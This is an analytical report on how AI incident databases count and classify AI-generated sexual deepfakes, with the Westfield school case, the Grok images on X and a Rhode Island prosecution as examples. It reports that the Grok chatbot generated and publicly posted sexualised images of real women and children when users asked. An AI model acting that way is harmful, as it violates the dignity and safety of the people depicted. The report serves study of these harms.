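*Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes how tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned in October 2023 that male classmates had fabricated and shared sexually explicit images of them. Fortune (2023) reports that the abuse took place that summer and that the school heard about it on 20 October. The AI Incident Database dates the images to October, so sources disagree on the month even for this well-documented case.

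The database has collected 57 reports on the case, Incident 597, but several retell the same Wall Street Journal story. CafeMom's *NJ Teens Allegedly Distributed 'Deepfake' Nude Photos of Female Classmates* (2023), for example, credits the Journal by way of the New York Post. Some of the later reports are mainly about bills in Congress that one of the girls and her mother were campaigning for.

None of this coverage gives the number of girls harmed. One article in the AI Incident Database refers to "an undisclosed number", and the database lists the harmed parties as "unnamed female students" and the girl who campaigned publicly. The number of images is also unknown.

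The campaign probably explains much of the attention to Westfield. Fake nudes of female students also circulated at a school in Issaquah, Washington, in 2023, but the AI Incident Database has only a few reports on that case. The editors' note on Westfield mentions a similar incident at Aledo High School in Texas, where a student made images of seven classmates. Each school's case is one incident in the database.

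### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, people on X began asking it to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Three estimates of the scale have circulated, and all of them count images.

The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) has the largest figure, about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably depicted minors. A program wrote the entry's summary from news articles, and the summary doesn't explain how the figure was estimated.

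Another estimate, which Booth cites, is 6,700 sexualised images an hour. It probably comes from an analysis that found thousands of such images an hour over a single day, which Bloomberg reported in an article listed by the AIID. Over twelve days, that rate would have produced about 1.9 million images, somewhat under two thirds of the larger estimate. The two figures are compatible if the rate varied or if the analysts defined "sexualised" differently. In at least one database, the hourly figure appears without its time unit. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers Global Backlash* (2026) lists a French-language article whose headline gives only "6,700 images", so a reader would take one hour's output for the total.

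Copyleaks, which sells an AI detector, used the simplest method. According to *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids*, its staff browsed Grok's public photo feed and applied "common sense criteria" to find sexualised alterations of women who seemed real. This can show that the abuse was happening and how easy it was to find, but it is a poor way to count cases, because the feed may be incomplete and another person might apply the criteria differently.

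None of these figures gives the number of victims. Three million images could depict three million people once each or 30,000 people a hundred times each, and the 23,000 images of minors could depict far fewer than 23,000 children. The AIID's record names two of the women depicted.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records nearly all of this under Incident 1329. The entry's 29 reports run from the first newspaper stories to a British lawmaker's lawsuit in July 2026, and include government investigations. The editors gave one victim a separate entry, *Incident 1385*. A US immigration agent shot her dead in Minneapolis, and users then asked Grok to sexualise pictures of her. This entry could have been a variant of Incident 1329, because it involves the same system, cause and kind of harm, but the editors' note describes it as part of the larger incident. Its only report, a Mother Jones article,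 is also listed under Incident 1329, so the two entries contain 29 distinct reports in total.

The AI Incident Database's count would be higher under a looser boundary. Its *xAI* and *Grok* pages list at least seven entries, but only two are about the wave of images on X that began in December. The others include an earlier case involving a famous singer, three criminal cases in which men allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of children, and an incident involving requests that Grok reveal the women and children whose faces officials had obscured in published files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

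The OECD's monitor has at least eight entries on that wave:

- 2 January 2026: *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors*
- 3 January: *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images*
- 5 January: *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations*
- 5 January: *EU Investigates Grok AI for Generating Illegal Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse Content*
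- 7 January: the entry with the French headline
- 21 January: *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content*
- 23 January: the entry with the figure of 3 million
- undated: *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals*

The four-day limit may explain the entries from late January, but it doesn't explain the five dated between 2 and 7 January, which the software apparently failed to group as one story. Some of the entries differ mainly in the official response they describe. An AIID editor would have added the EU's investigation to the existing incident, while the OECD's software recorded it as a new one.

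### Events, reports, victims and images

The record of a third case, the AIID's Incident 1826, does include a victim count. US prosecutors allege that a former gymnastics and dance instructor in Rhode Island used AI tools, including Grok, to make sexual images of children he knew.

| Unit of count | Westfield | Grok images on X | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 in the AIID | 2 in the AIID, at least 8 in the OECD's monitor | 1 in the AIID |
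| Reports in the AIID | 57 | 29 | 3 |
| Victims | more than one, total undisclosed | no estimate | more than 50 girls |
| Images | undisclosed | about 3 million in 12 days | not given |

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the AIID's totals in March 2026 as 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. The Westfield case has fourteen times that average. It also has about twice as many reports as the Grok case, although Westfield involved some of the girls at a single school and Grok produced millions of images. The Rhode Island case, with more than 50 known victims, has fewer reports than the average incident.

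The number of reports therefore measures press interest and would be a bad guide to priorities. Counting each Grok image as an incident would also be misleading, because that one episode would outnumber all the AIID's other incidents by about 2,000 to one, and car crashes and wrongful arrests would be too small a share to see on a chart. Merging reports and images into events avoids both problems, but it makes a harm that affects a great many people in a few large episodes look tiny. The wave of Grok images added two incidents to the AIID's total, the same number that two unrelated errors by lawyers using chatbots could have added.

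Counting victims is the most useful way to find concentrated harm, because a rate needs people in both the numerator and the denominator. But Atherton and McGregor's list of the fields in an incident record doesn't include the number of victims. An editor who knows the number can write it into the title or description, as happened with Aledo and Rhode Island, but a program that adds up categories will not find it there. A separate field with a minimum and a maximum would be an easy improvement, even if editors often had to leave the maximum blank.

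### What never gets in

The best check on the databases' coverage is a search by WIRED and the publication Indicator for publicly reported incidents of sexual deepfakes at schools since 2023, described in WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought*. Indicator's map shows 88 cases in 28 countries, with more than 640 victims. One case in North America had over 60 victims, nearly a tenth of the total. Many of the articles about these cases give no number of victims, so the true total is higher even for these 88.

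UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children in 11 countries in a single year is almost 1,900 times as large. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because UNICEF's includes abuse unrelated to school. But even if only one in ten of UNICEF's cases involved classmates, the map would still include fewer than one victim in 180. A more thorough search of the press would not close that gap. WIRED and Indicator also relied on public reports, so their work can show how many of the cases journalists covered are missing from a general database, but very little about the cases journalists missed.

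Many cases are lost early, before they become public. Some victims never learn that the images exist, and many who do know tell nobody, as the surveys found. When a school finds out, it may not report the case. 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?* describes a high school in Washington state where administrators did not report that students had made fake nudes of about seven classmates, which alarmed the police. The details are public because 404 Media obtained the police report. WIRED notes that schools and police often deal with cases privately.

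Protecting minors' privacy is a good reason for some of that silence, but it seems to keep out numbers more often than whole cases. The Westfield case has 57 reports, though the number of girls was not disclosed, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out a victim's name unless it is needed to understand the event. A school could usually publish a total without identifying anyone, but if there were only two or three victims in a small year group, even the total might let classmates guess who they were.

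Language also affects which events enter the databases. WIRED says that its cases come mostly from English-language reporting. It found nearly 30 in North America and about a dozen in Australia and East Asia combined, although the ten-country survey found a high rate of abuse among women in South Korea. Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news. The OECD's software is less limited to English, since its Grok entries include articles in Spanish, French, Indonesian and Romanian.

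Interest may also fade as a harm becomes common. Atherton told Booth that present harms should not become "part of the background noise". An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, finds that some of its 14 themes receive a shrinking share of coverage over time. The 2023 Westfield case has 57 reports and the 2026 Rhode Island case has three, which fits this idea but is weak evidence for it. The Issaquah case got little coverage in the same year as Westfield, and the Rhode Island case may yet go to trial and attract more. If interest does fade, a database could show sexual deepfakes declining while the number of victims rose.

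Under-reporting would matter less for concentration if it affected everyone equally. If the databases recorded one in a thousand female victims and one in a thousand male victims, the totals would be far too low but the rate ratio would be right. In general,

$$\text{recorded rate ratio} = \text{true rate ratio}\times\frac{q_w}{q_m}$$

where $q_w$ is the chance that a female victim's case enters the database and $q_m$ is the same chance for a male victim. If women are truly three times as likely to be victims, and their cases are twice as likely to get in, the database will show a ratio of six. There are reasons to expect an error in either direction. Journalists have covered schools where boys made images of girls, while boys facing sextortion tend to turn up in confidential hotline reports, which would make the recorded ratio too high. If women are less likely to discover the images, it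 would be too low. Nobody has measured $q_w$ or $q_m$, so a ratio calculated from incident records alone could be wrong by a large factor.

### Records to learn from

The people who run the databases mostly accept these limits. Atherton and McGregor write that the AIID is not a complete census, that a lack of records is no evidence of a lack of incidents, and that researchers should not treat counts as safety rates without a sound denominator. The OECD calls its collection a subset of the world's incidents and a useful starting point. Booth reports that Atherton defends relying on the press because news remains one of the best public sources available, even though it covers "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

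The AIID's stated purpose is to help people avoid repeating bad outcomes, and completeness matters much less for that. A head teacher who reads the Westfield reports can learn what happens when a school handles such a case badly, and would learn little more from the eighty-eighth similar case. Merging is also sensible for this purpose, because it spares readers repeated accounts of the same event.

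The defence is weaker when the database is used to decide what deserves attention. The AI Incident Database's explanation of its approach cites aviation, where decades of learning from accidents cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold after 1970. But aviation could calculate that rate because it had a reliable count of deaths and a figure for passenger miles. Readers also use the database's totals as statistics, whatever the editors advise. Booth's article, for example, uses AIID counts to report that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022, though it includes Atherton's caution that growing media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise in incidents.

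Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, is working with the AIID and others on a way to interpret incident counts using techniques from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists also work from incomplete reports, because most people with flu never see a doctor, so they compare reported cases with surveys of the whole population. Such surveys already exist for sexual deepfakes, but the databases would have to add the number of victims in each incident and some record of who they were.

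## Which category image-based sexual abuse is given

An editor, a researcher or a language model puts each incident in a database into a category, and most published statistics are totals per category. Image-based sexual abuse has no agreed category. One example is enough to compare the main schemes. A 15-year-old boy uses a nudification tool to turn a photograph of a girl in his class, also 15, into a fake nude, and other pupils pass it around. Nobody asks her for money, and everyone who sees the image knows it is fake.

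### The MIT repository's domains

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository with two taxonomies, one for the kind of harm and one for its cause. The first has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
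| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competition between developers; governance failure; environmental harm |
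| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The example belongs under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. This subdomain covers using AI to gain "a personal advantage over others", and its examples are plagiarism, impersonating someone for money and "creating humiliating or sexual imagery". Slattery and colleagues explain in their supplementary notes that people make sexual images to injure someone socially or to manipulate them. That may well describe the boy's motive, but the subdomain's name doesn't fit what he did, because he defrauded nobody and his classmates know the picture is fake.

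Exposure to toxic content is another possible category, because its description mentions child sexual abuse material. However, the description concerns AI that exposes users to harmful content, so the people harmed are those who see it. On that reading, the other pupils who see the images are victims, but the girl depicted in them isn't.

Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks span several domains, but their coders put each risk in "the single most relevant category". One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

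Sexual imagery probably ended up with fraud because of how Slattery and colleagues built their taxonomy. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used it to code as many of the collected risks as they could, revised it to accommodate the rest, and repeated the process. Language models at the time produced text, which people can use for fraud. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned AI safety, security weaknesses and governance failures, not sexual imagery, which presumably went into an existing category. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that classify only one kind of risk, so a specialist taxonomy of sexual abuse could not have changed the result.

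On the website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, fraud is subdomain 4.2, and 4.3 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The March 2026 version of the paper by Slattery and colleagues swaps the two numbers, as does the AI Incident Database's page for the MIT taxonomy. That page also gives 23 subdomains, because it omits multi-agent risks. It lists 193 incidents under 4.3, so someone who looked up that number on the MIT website would conclude that there had been 193 cyberattacks and weapons cases. The page's other totals imply that there were only 6. Citing the subdomain by name is safer.

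### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy has three variables, each with three possible values.

- **Entity** is whose decision or action causes the risk: a human, an AI system, or "other" if the cause is unclear or lies in the interaction between the two.
- **Intent** is "intentional" if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, "unintentional" if it was unexpected, and "other" if the source does not specify.
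- **Timing** is before deployment, after deployment, or "other" if the risk spans both or the source gives no time.

Each risk gets one value for each variable, which makes 27 possible combinations. The example's values are human, intentional and post-deployment, the most common combination in the repository. It accounts for 18% of all risks and would also fit phishing, exam cheating and most cyberattacks. "Human" here refers to the boy, so the classification cannot also record the role of the people who built the nudification tool.

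The labels are also less reliable for incidents than the definitions suggest. Software classified 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's page. It attributed 699 to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to other causes, and marked 416 as intentional. Even if every incident with a human or other cause was marked intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents were attributed to AI. Some of these labels may be correct, because the definition of "intentional" includes an AI that someone programmed to deceive. But a classifier could easily attribute a fake nude to AI because software made the image.

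None of the 27 combinations of labels describes the person harmed. For example, a fake nude of a schoolgirl and a phishing email to a pensioner get the same three labels.

### Other schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closest to having a category for this abuse. The Generative AI Profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The eleventh, "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", includes synthetic child sexual abuse material and "nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) of adults". The girl's case falls under synthetic child sexual abuse material because of her age.

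Image-based sexual abuse fits best under malicious uses, one of six areas in the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) attributes a somewhat different six to the same paper, probably taken from a later version by the same group. Both lists include malicious use, but the catalog's list also includes representation and toxicity, which a coder might prefer.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* also summarises a 2023 taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which has five kinds of harm. Three concern how systems represent people, allocate resources or opportunities, or serve some users worse than others. The other two are interpersonal harms and harms to the social system. Image-based sexual abuse of one pupil by another most obviously fits under interpersonal harms.

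Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* for the general public. They complain that existing taxonomies "reflect the goals and biases of their creators" and use inconsistent terms. The girl's humiliation would most likely fall under their category for psychological harm, though a coder might also consider the harm to her reputation.

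MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests chat models against a list of 12 hazards. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, child sexual exploitation covers responses that describe, enable or encourage the sexual abuse of anyone under 18. The list classifies what a chatbot writes, so it would apply to a chatbot that helped the boy but not to the image itself. MLCommons counts child sexual exploitation as a physical hazard, although nobody touched the girl. If she were 18, the hazard would change to sex-related crimes, which include sharing intimate content without consent, according to the AI Alliance, an industry group.

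*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) puts non-consensual sexual images under abusive or violent content, together with threats and harassment.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. In one incident, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nudes of female classmates and shared them in messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues coded it as sexualization, within a category for representation, dignity and social identity. They decided against psychological harm because the girls were harmed by how others saw them, not by their own use of a system.

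| Scheme | Category for the example | What shares the category |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Investment scams, blackmail, plagiarised essays |
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Most deliberate misuse of AI |
| NIST | Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Intimate images of adults, other obscene imagery |
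| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Malicious uses | Other deliberate misuse |
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal harms | Other harms between people |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Psychological harm | Other mental harm |
| MLCommons | Child sexual exploitation | Other sexual abuse of under-18s |
| Solaiman and colleagues | Abusive or violent content | Threats and harassment |
| Jiao and colleagues | Sexualization | Other sexual depictions of minors |

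The schemes differ partly because they classify different things. "Malicious uses" describes what the boy did, "psychological harm" describes what the girl suffered, and NIST's category describes the image. All three can apply to one event, so a database that allows only one category leaves out the other two. The codebook that Jiao and colleagues used also had a code for dehumanization or objectification, which would fit a fake nude well. They applied it to none of their 1,331 incidents, presumably because they had already coded those cases as sexualization.

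### Where groups appear

In the MIT domains, groups appear mainly under discrimination and toxicity. The unfair discrimination subdomain covers unequal treatment "by AI", often based on race or gender. In the example, the boy, not the AI, chose to target a girl, so a coder could reasonably decide that the case is not discrimination. The unequal performance subdomain covers systems that work less well for some groups. Its description is clearly about people who lose the benefits of a useful system, so it doesn't suit a tool that causes harm when it works properly. Read literally, it might even include nudification tools that fail on pictures of men, but men would then be the group the tool serves badly.

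NIST separates bias from abusive content even more sharply. It lists harmful bias as the sixth of its 12 risks, and a footnote suggests grouping bias with technical faults in the model and abusive content with human misuse. An organisation that followed this suggestion would look for unequal harm among its model's errors and might never ask whether people were misusing the product mostly against women. NIST's definition of bias does mention amplifying "historical, societal, and systemic biases", and a coder could argue that fake nudes of girls amplify such biases. Few coders are likely to do so, because another risk covers abusive images by name.

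Solaiman and colleagues come closest to an exception, since their section on abusive content notes that abuse can fall unequally on groups such as women and girls. But this description applies to the whole category and doesn't distinguish between incidents within it. A school case with female victims and one with male victims would each count as one incident of abusive content.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report from a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, that discussions of AI safety concentrate on the people who use a system or see its output and neglect others whose lives it affects. They compare this with car safety, where a standard can protect only the driver or also protect pedestrians. The girl in the example is in the pedestrian's position. They also acknowledge that existing taxonomies probably over-represent the views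 of developers.

Several schemes distinguish victims by age. NIST separates children from adults within one risk, and MLCommons gives children their own hazard. François and colleagues keep child safety apart from other content problems because possessing child sexual abuse material is illegal in many countries, which makes testing difficult. The legal reason is sound, but the separation splits one kind of abuse at age 18. In Thorn's survey, women aged 18 to 20 reported deepfake nudes more often than younger girls did, and a benchmark that reported only on child exploitation would miss these women. No scheme in the table has a comparable division by sex.

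### Merging abuse with fraud

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation is one of the largest subdomains in the incident data. The AI Incident Database's page and an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* both give counts.

| | AI Incident Database's page | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents classified | 988 | about 1,220 |
| Malicious actors, whole domain | 283 (29%) | 426 (35%) |
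| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 (20%) | 329 (27%) |
| Fraud subdomain as a share of its domain | 68% | 77% |

(The tracker page gives the 35% but not the total, which is 426 divided by 0.35.)

Both columns present fraud as a major AI problem, but neither page shows how many of the 193 or 329 incidents were investment scams and how many were fake nudes. The tracker also lists each system's main purpose, most commonly making deepfake videos. This doesn't separate scams from fake nudes either, because scammers use deepfake videos of celebrities to advertise fake investments. The current tracker page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative still puts the great majority of malicious-actor incidents under fraud.

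The ranking of subdomains could change if sexual imagery had its own. On the AI Incident Database's page, the five largest subdomains are lack of robustness (253), fraud (193), unfair discrimination (115), false information (105) and disinformation and surveillance (84). If, hypothetically, 90 of the 193 fraud incidents were sexual imagery, fraud would fall from second place to fourth, with 103 incidents, and sexual imagery would be fifth, ahead of disinformation and surveillance. The true figure could be well above or below 90, and finding it would require reading the reports.

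Merging also makes trends impossible to interpret. The tracker covers about 230 more incidents than the AI Incident Database's page, and its fraud subdomain has 136 more. If the software labelled the shared incidents the same way both times, more than half of the added incidents went into that subdomain. The increase might come from scams, sexual deepfakes or both, and the two harms call for different responses. Banks can delay suspicious payments and warn their customers, but a girl whose classmates have a fake picture of her needs the image removed quickly. Because the girls in Almendralejo never used the tool, Jiao and colleagues recommend checking that the person depicted has consented before a system generates an image.

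The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written for governments, also combines deepfake pornography with other generated content when it charts the number of "content generation" events in the OECD's monitor. Its entry on blackmail and extortion covers fake intimate images whose makers demand money. The example does not fit that entry because nobody made a demand. Sextortion does, and its victims are overwhelmingly boys in the reports the IWF receives from under-18s. A category defined by extortion could therefore show the form of this abuse that falls mostly on boys while leaving out pictures that circulate among classmates. The report's text does say that non-consensual intimate imagery overwhelmingly targets women and girls.

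### The case for broad categories

Broad categories cover more, including the new forms of abuse that constantly appear. Very narrow categories can contain too few incidents to be useful. If a category averages five incidents a year, chance alone will often move the count between three and seven, so an apparent doubling may not reflect a real change.

A common list of moderately broad headings also makes it easier for researchers to compare documents. The 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and their terms overlap. "Privacy", for instance, can mean a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. With 200 narrow headings, most documents would not cover most of them.

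Agreement between coders is a third reason. Researchers often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between coders and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 supports firm conclusions and anything between 0.67 and 0.80 supports tentative ones. Two members of the team of Jiao and colleagues coded incidents independently, and on a random sample of 150 their alpha was 0.73 for the broad categories of harm. It was 0.67 for what had gone wrong, where coders had to draw fine distinctions such as the one between improper and malicious use. The 0.73 does not cover the narrower codes, including sexualization, so their reliability is unknown.

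According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the language model its tracker uses agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The Initiative still advises readers to treat the tracker's patterns as indicative.

Agreement between coders is a weak reason for this particular merger. Coders disagree when categories overlap, and a fake nude of a schoolgirl is hard to confuse with a fake investment advertisement. Sextortion is harder to classify because it is both sexual and financial, but a simple rule could settle it, such as giving priority to the sexual image. Comparison with earlier statistics is not a strong reason either. The MIT team could split the fraud subdomain into sexual imagery and everything else, and anyone who wanted the old total could add the two together.

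### What a separate category would reveal

A separate category would show how many recorded incidents involve image-based sexual abuse, a number now hidden in the fraud total. It would also let later researchers who want to know the victims' sex go straight to the relevant reports instead of searching 329 incidents for them.

But it would not show who was harmed, as the dataset from Jiao and colleagues demonstrates. The dataset has two codes for this abuse. Sexualization, which covers sexual depictions of minors made or altered with AI, has 316 incidents. Sexual exploitation, which covers distributing or selling such depictions, has 131. Together they account for 447 incidents, a third of the collection. The dataset cannot show how many of these had female victims, because the coders did not record who was harmed. The victims are known to be minors only because Jiao and colleagues chose incidents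 that involved minors. The boundary between the codes is also uncertain, since the students in Almendralejo both made and distributed the images.

An outside figure, such as the IWF's finding that 97% of AI-generated abuse images show girls, can't fill the gap. The IWF counted images that its analysts found, while Jiao and colleagues counted incidents, most of them from news coverage. Many or none of the 131 sexual exploitation cases could involve sextortion of boys, and a total of 447 is compatible with any rate ratio.

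Jiao and colleagues recommend that future work code the harmed party as a child who used the system, a child who did not, a caregiver or an institution. This would be an improvement, because it would distinguish the girls in Almendralejo from a child harmed while using a chatbot, but it would not record the harmed party's sex. Neither would the fields they propose for mandatory incident reports, which include the child's age band and whether the system depicted the child.

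Making the group part of the category, as MLCommons does with age, works only for one or two groups. Combining 24 subdomains with six groups would create 144 categories, many of them empty, and harm to a girl with a disability would belong in at least two. It is simpler to record the kind of harm and the people harmed in separate fields and let analysts combine them. The CSET taxonomy has a field for the groups harmed.

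## How the records describe the people harmed

The AIID has an affected-group field, which identifies the victims of many sexual deepfakes as girls or women. But editors fill it with labels that overlap and change over time, so the totals for different labels can't be meaningfully added together. The CSET taxonomy has a group field with a fixed list of values, but its annotators covered only about one incident in six, and their rules don't make clear whether a sexual deepfake of a woman belongs in that field.

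### Labels in the AI Incident Database

Editors label the people harmed using a shared registry, which also holds the names of companies, products and offenders. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to start with the narrowest group that accurately describes the victims. Editors can then add broader labels that the sources support. An elderly victim of a local scam would appear as "elderly scam victims", and a politician impersonated in a political deepfake would appear by name and under "public officials".

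The labels on a case can change a lot even when nothing new has happened. The table compares the harmed parties listed for the Westfield High School case on two AI Incident Database pages, *Unnamed female students* in June 2026 and *Girls* in December.

| Harmed party in the Westfield case | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed female students | yes | no |
| Unnamed female students at Westfield High School | no | yes |
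| The girl who campaigned publicly, by name | yes | yes |
| Girls | no | yes |
| Women and girls | no | yes |
| Adolescent girls | no | yes |
| Victims of deepfake abuse | no | yes |
| Educational communities | no | yes |
| Privacy | no | yes |
| Epistemic integrity | yes | yes |

The case had 57 reports on both dates. A researcher who counted incidents under "Girls" in June would have missed it, but would have found a case in Valencia, Spain, with only three reports. The December labels are much better for finding cases, but any rise in the "Girls" total between the two dates is partly due to relabelling. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two labels can also change totals, and advise researchers to record when they took their data.

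"Privacy" and "Epistemic integrity" (roughly, people's ability to tell what is true) are in the table because the field also covers interests and institutions. The number of labels on an incident therefore does not measure how many people or groups it harmed.

The labels also overlap. The AI Incident Database's *Women* and *Women and girls* pages each begin with their four most-reported incidents. Three incidents appear in both lists: Amazon's experimental hiring tool, Google advertisements and deepfakes of female video streamers. Adding the four incidents at the top of the *Girls* page brings the total to twelve entries but only eight different incidents.

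Editors do not apply the narrower labels consistently. At Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania, two students allegedly made hundreds of sexualised images of classmates and other girls, and the authorities identified 60 victims, 59 of them minors. That case is under "Girls" and "Women and girls" but apparently not under "Adolescent girls". A case at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, an Australian school, is under "Adolescent girls", although its description gives the ages of the 50 victims as 9 to 12. (The numbers may be school years that an editor mistook for ages.)

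Some labels describe the abuse without giving the victim's sex. The AI Incident Database's *Victims of non-consensual deepfakes* page links to "Victims of deepfake abuse", "Victims of deepfake child abuse", "People depicted in non-consensual intimate imagery" and "Minors depicted in deepfake pornography". The page includes the American Sunlight Project's study of Congress as an incident. The incident's description gives the number of women among the victims, but a program that counts labels would find only "Congresswomen", "Politicians" and similar terms. The 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea, which used pictures of female classmates, teachers and neighbours, is listed under both "Women" and "General public".

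The registry also lists offenders alongside victims. The Lancaster record lists "Students" and "Minors" both as the harmed parties and as the people who used the system. On the "Girls" page, "Boys" and "Men and boys" appear as the people who used the system, so anyone who counted male victims by searching for those labels alone would be counting offenders.

A researcher could still get a usable count of recorded incidents with at least one female victim by listing every label that implies one, collecting the incidents with any of those labels in the harmed-party field, and removing duplicates. The list would have to include one-off labels such as "Salta teenage girls", and the count would miss incidents that editors labelled only with a term such as "High school students". It wouldn't give the number of victims, although a few labels do contain one, such as "Up to 60 unnamed students at Gladstone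 Park Secondary College".

Atherton and McGregor's list of preferred terms includes "Road users" and "Parties to legal proceedings" as standard terms for harmed parties, but has none for women, girls, men or boys. If these four were added, and editors applied one or more whenever a source gave the victims' sex and approximate age, comparing female with male cases would be much easier. Editors could keep the narrower labels alongside them.

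### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

Titles in the OECD's monitor are a poor guide to who was harmed. Of the titles of its eight entries on the Grok images, three mention minors or children and none mentions women, although most of the coverage concerned photographs of women. Someone skimming them would conclude that this was mainly a child-safety problem. The term "non-consensual" indicates that an image has a victim but doesn't specify the victim's sex.

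According to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), the AIAAIC Repository had only high-level structured information in 2023, and its organisers planned to start work on a harm taxonomy that June. The taxonomy that followed, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on existing taxonomies and a large repository of documented incidents. Its categories, such as psychological harm, describe what people suffered, so they do not give the victims' sex.

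### CSET's group field

Of the three taxonomies that outside groups have applied to the AIID, only CSET's has a field for groups. CSET's annotators can choose several characteristics from a fixed list for each incident. Two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review the results, and CSET then checks a random selection.

The first edition covered 100 incidents. It recorded the basis on which harms were unevenly distributed, most often race (23 incidents), sex (13), religion (7), national origin or immigrant status (6) and age (5), according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. The database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early article about this edition, reported that most incidents affected demographic groups unevenly. Of the uneven harms, 30% were distributed by race and 19% by sex.

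The second edition has a similar field. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives the field's totals, both for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. That definition requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and a harm to some person, place or thing.

| Basis | All annotated incidents | Meeting CSET's definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
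| Race | 43 | 37 |
| Sex | 21 | 18 |
| Nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status | 12 | 10 |
| Disability | 11 | 10 |
| Religion | 11 | 11 |
| Sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 | 7 |
| Financial means | 9 | 6 |
| Age | 8 | 7 |
| Geography | 8 | 5 |
| Ideology | 2 | 2 |
| Familial status or pregnancy | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a proper count of incidents, which is a clear advantage over the AIID's own labels. The rows can't be added to get a total, because an incident that harmed Black women could be in two of them. The first column adds up to 137 but could represent anywhere from 43 to 137 incidents.

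The table also covers a small and dated part of the database. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The AIID's numbering has since passed 1,830, so about five in six incidents have no CSET annotation, including all those from the wave of Grok images. Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the annotated incidents were not a random sample. The ratio of 43 to 21 therefore does not show that AI harms in general fall along lines of race twice as often as lines of sex.

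### Whether a sexual deepfake counts

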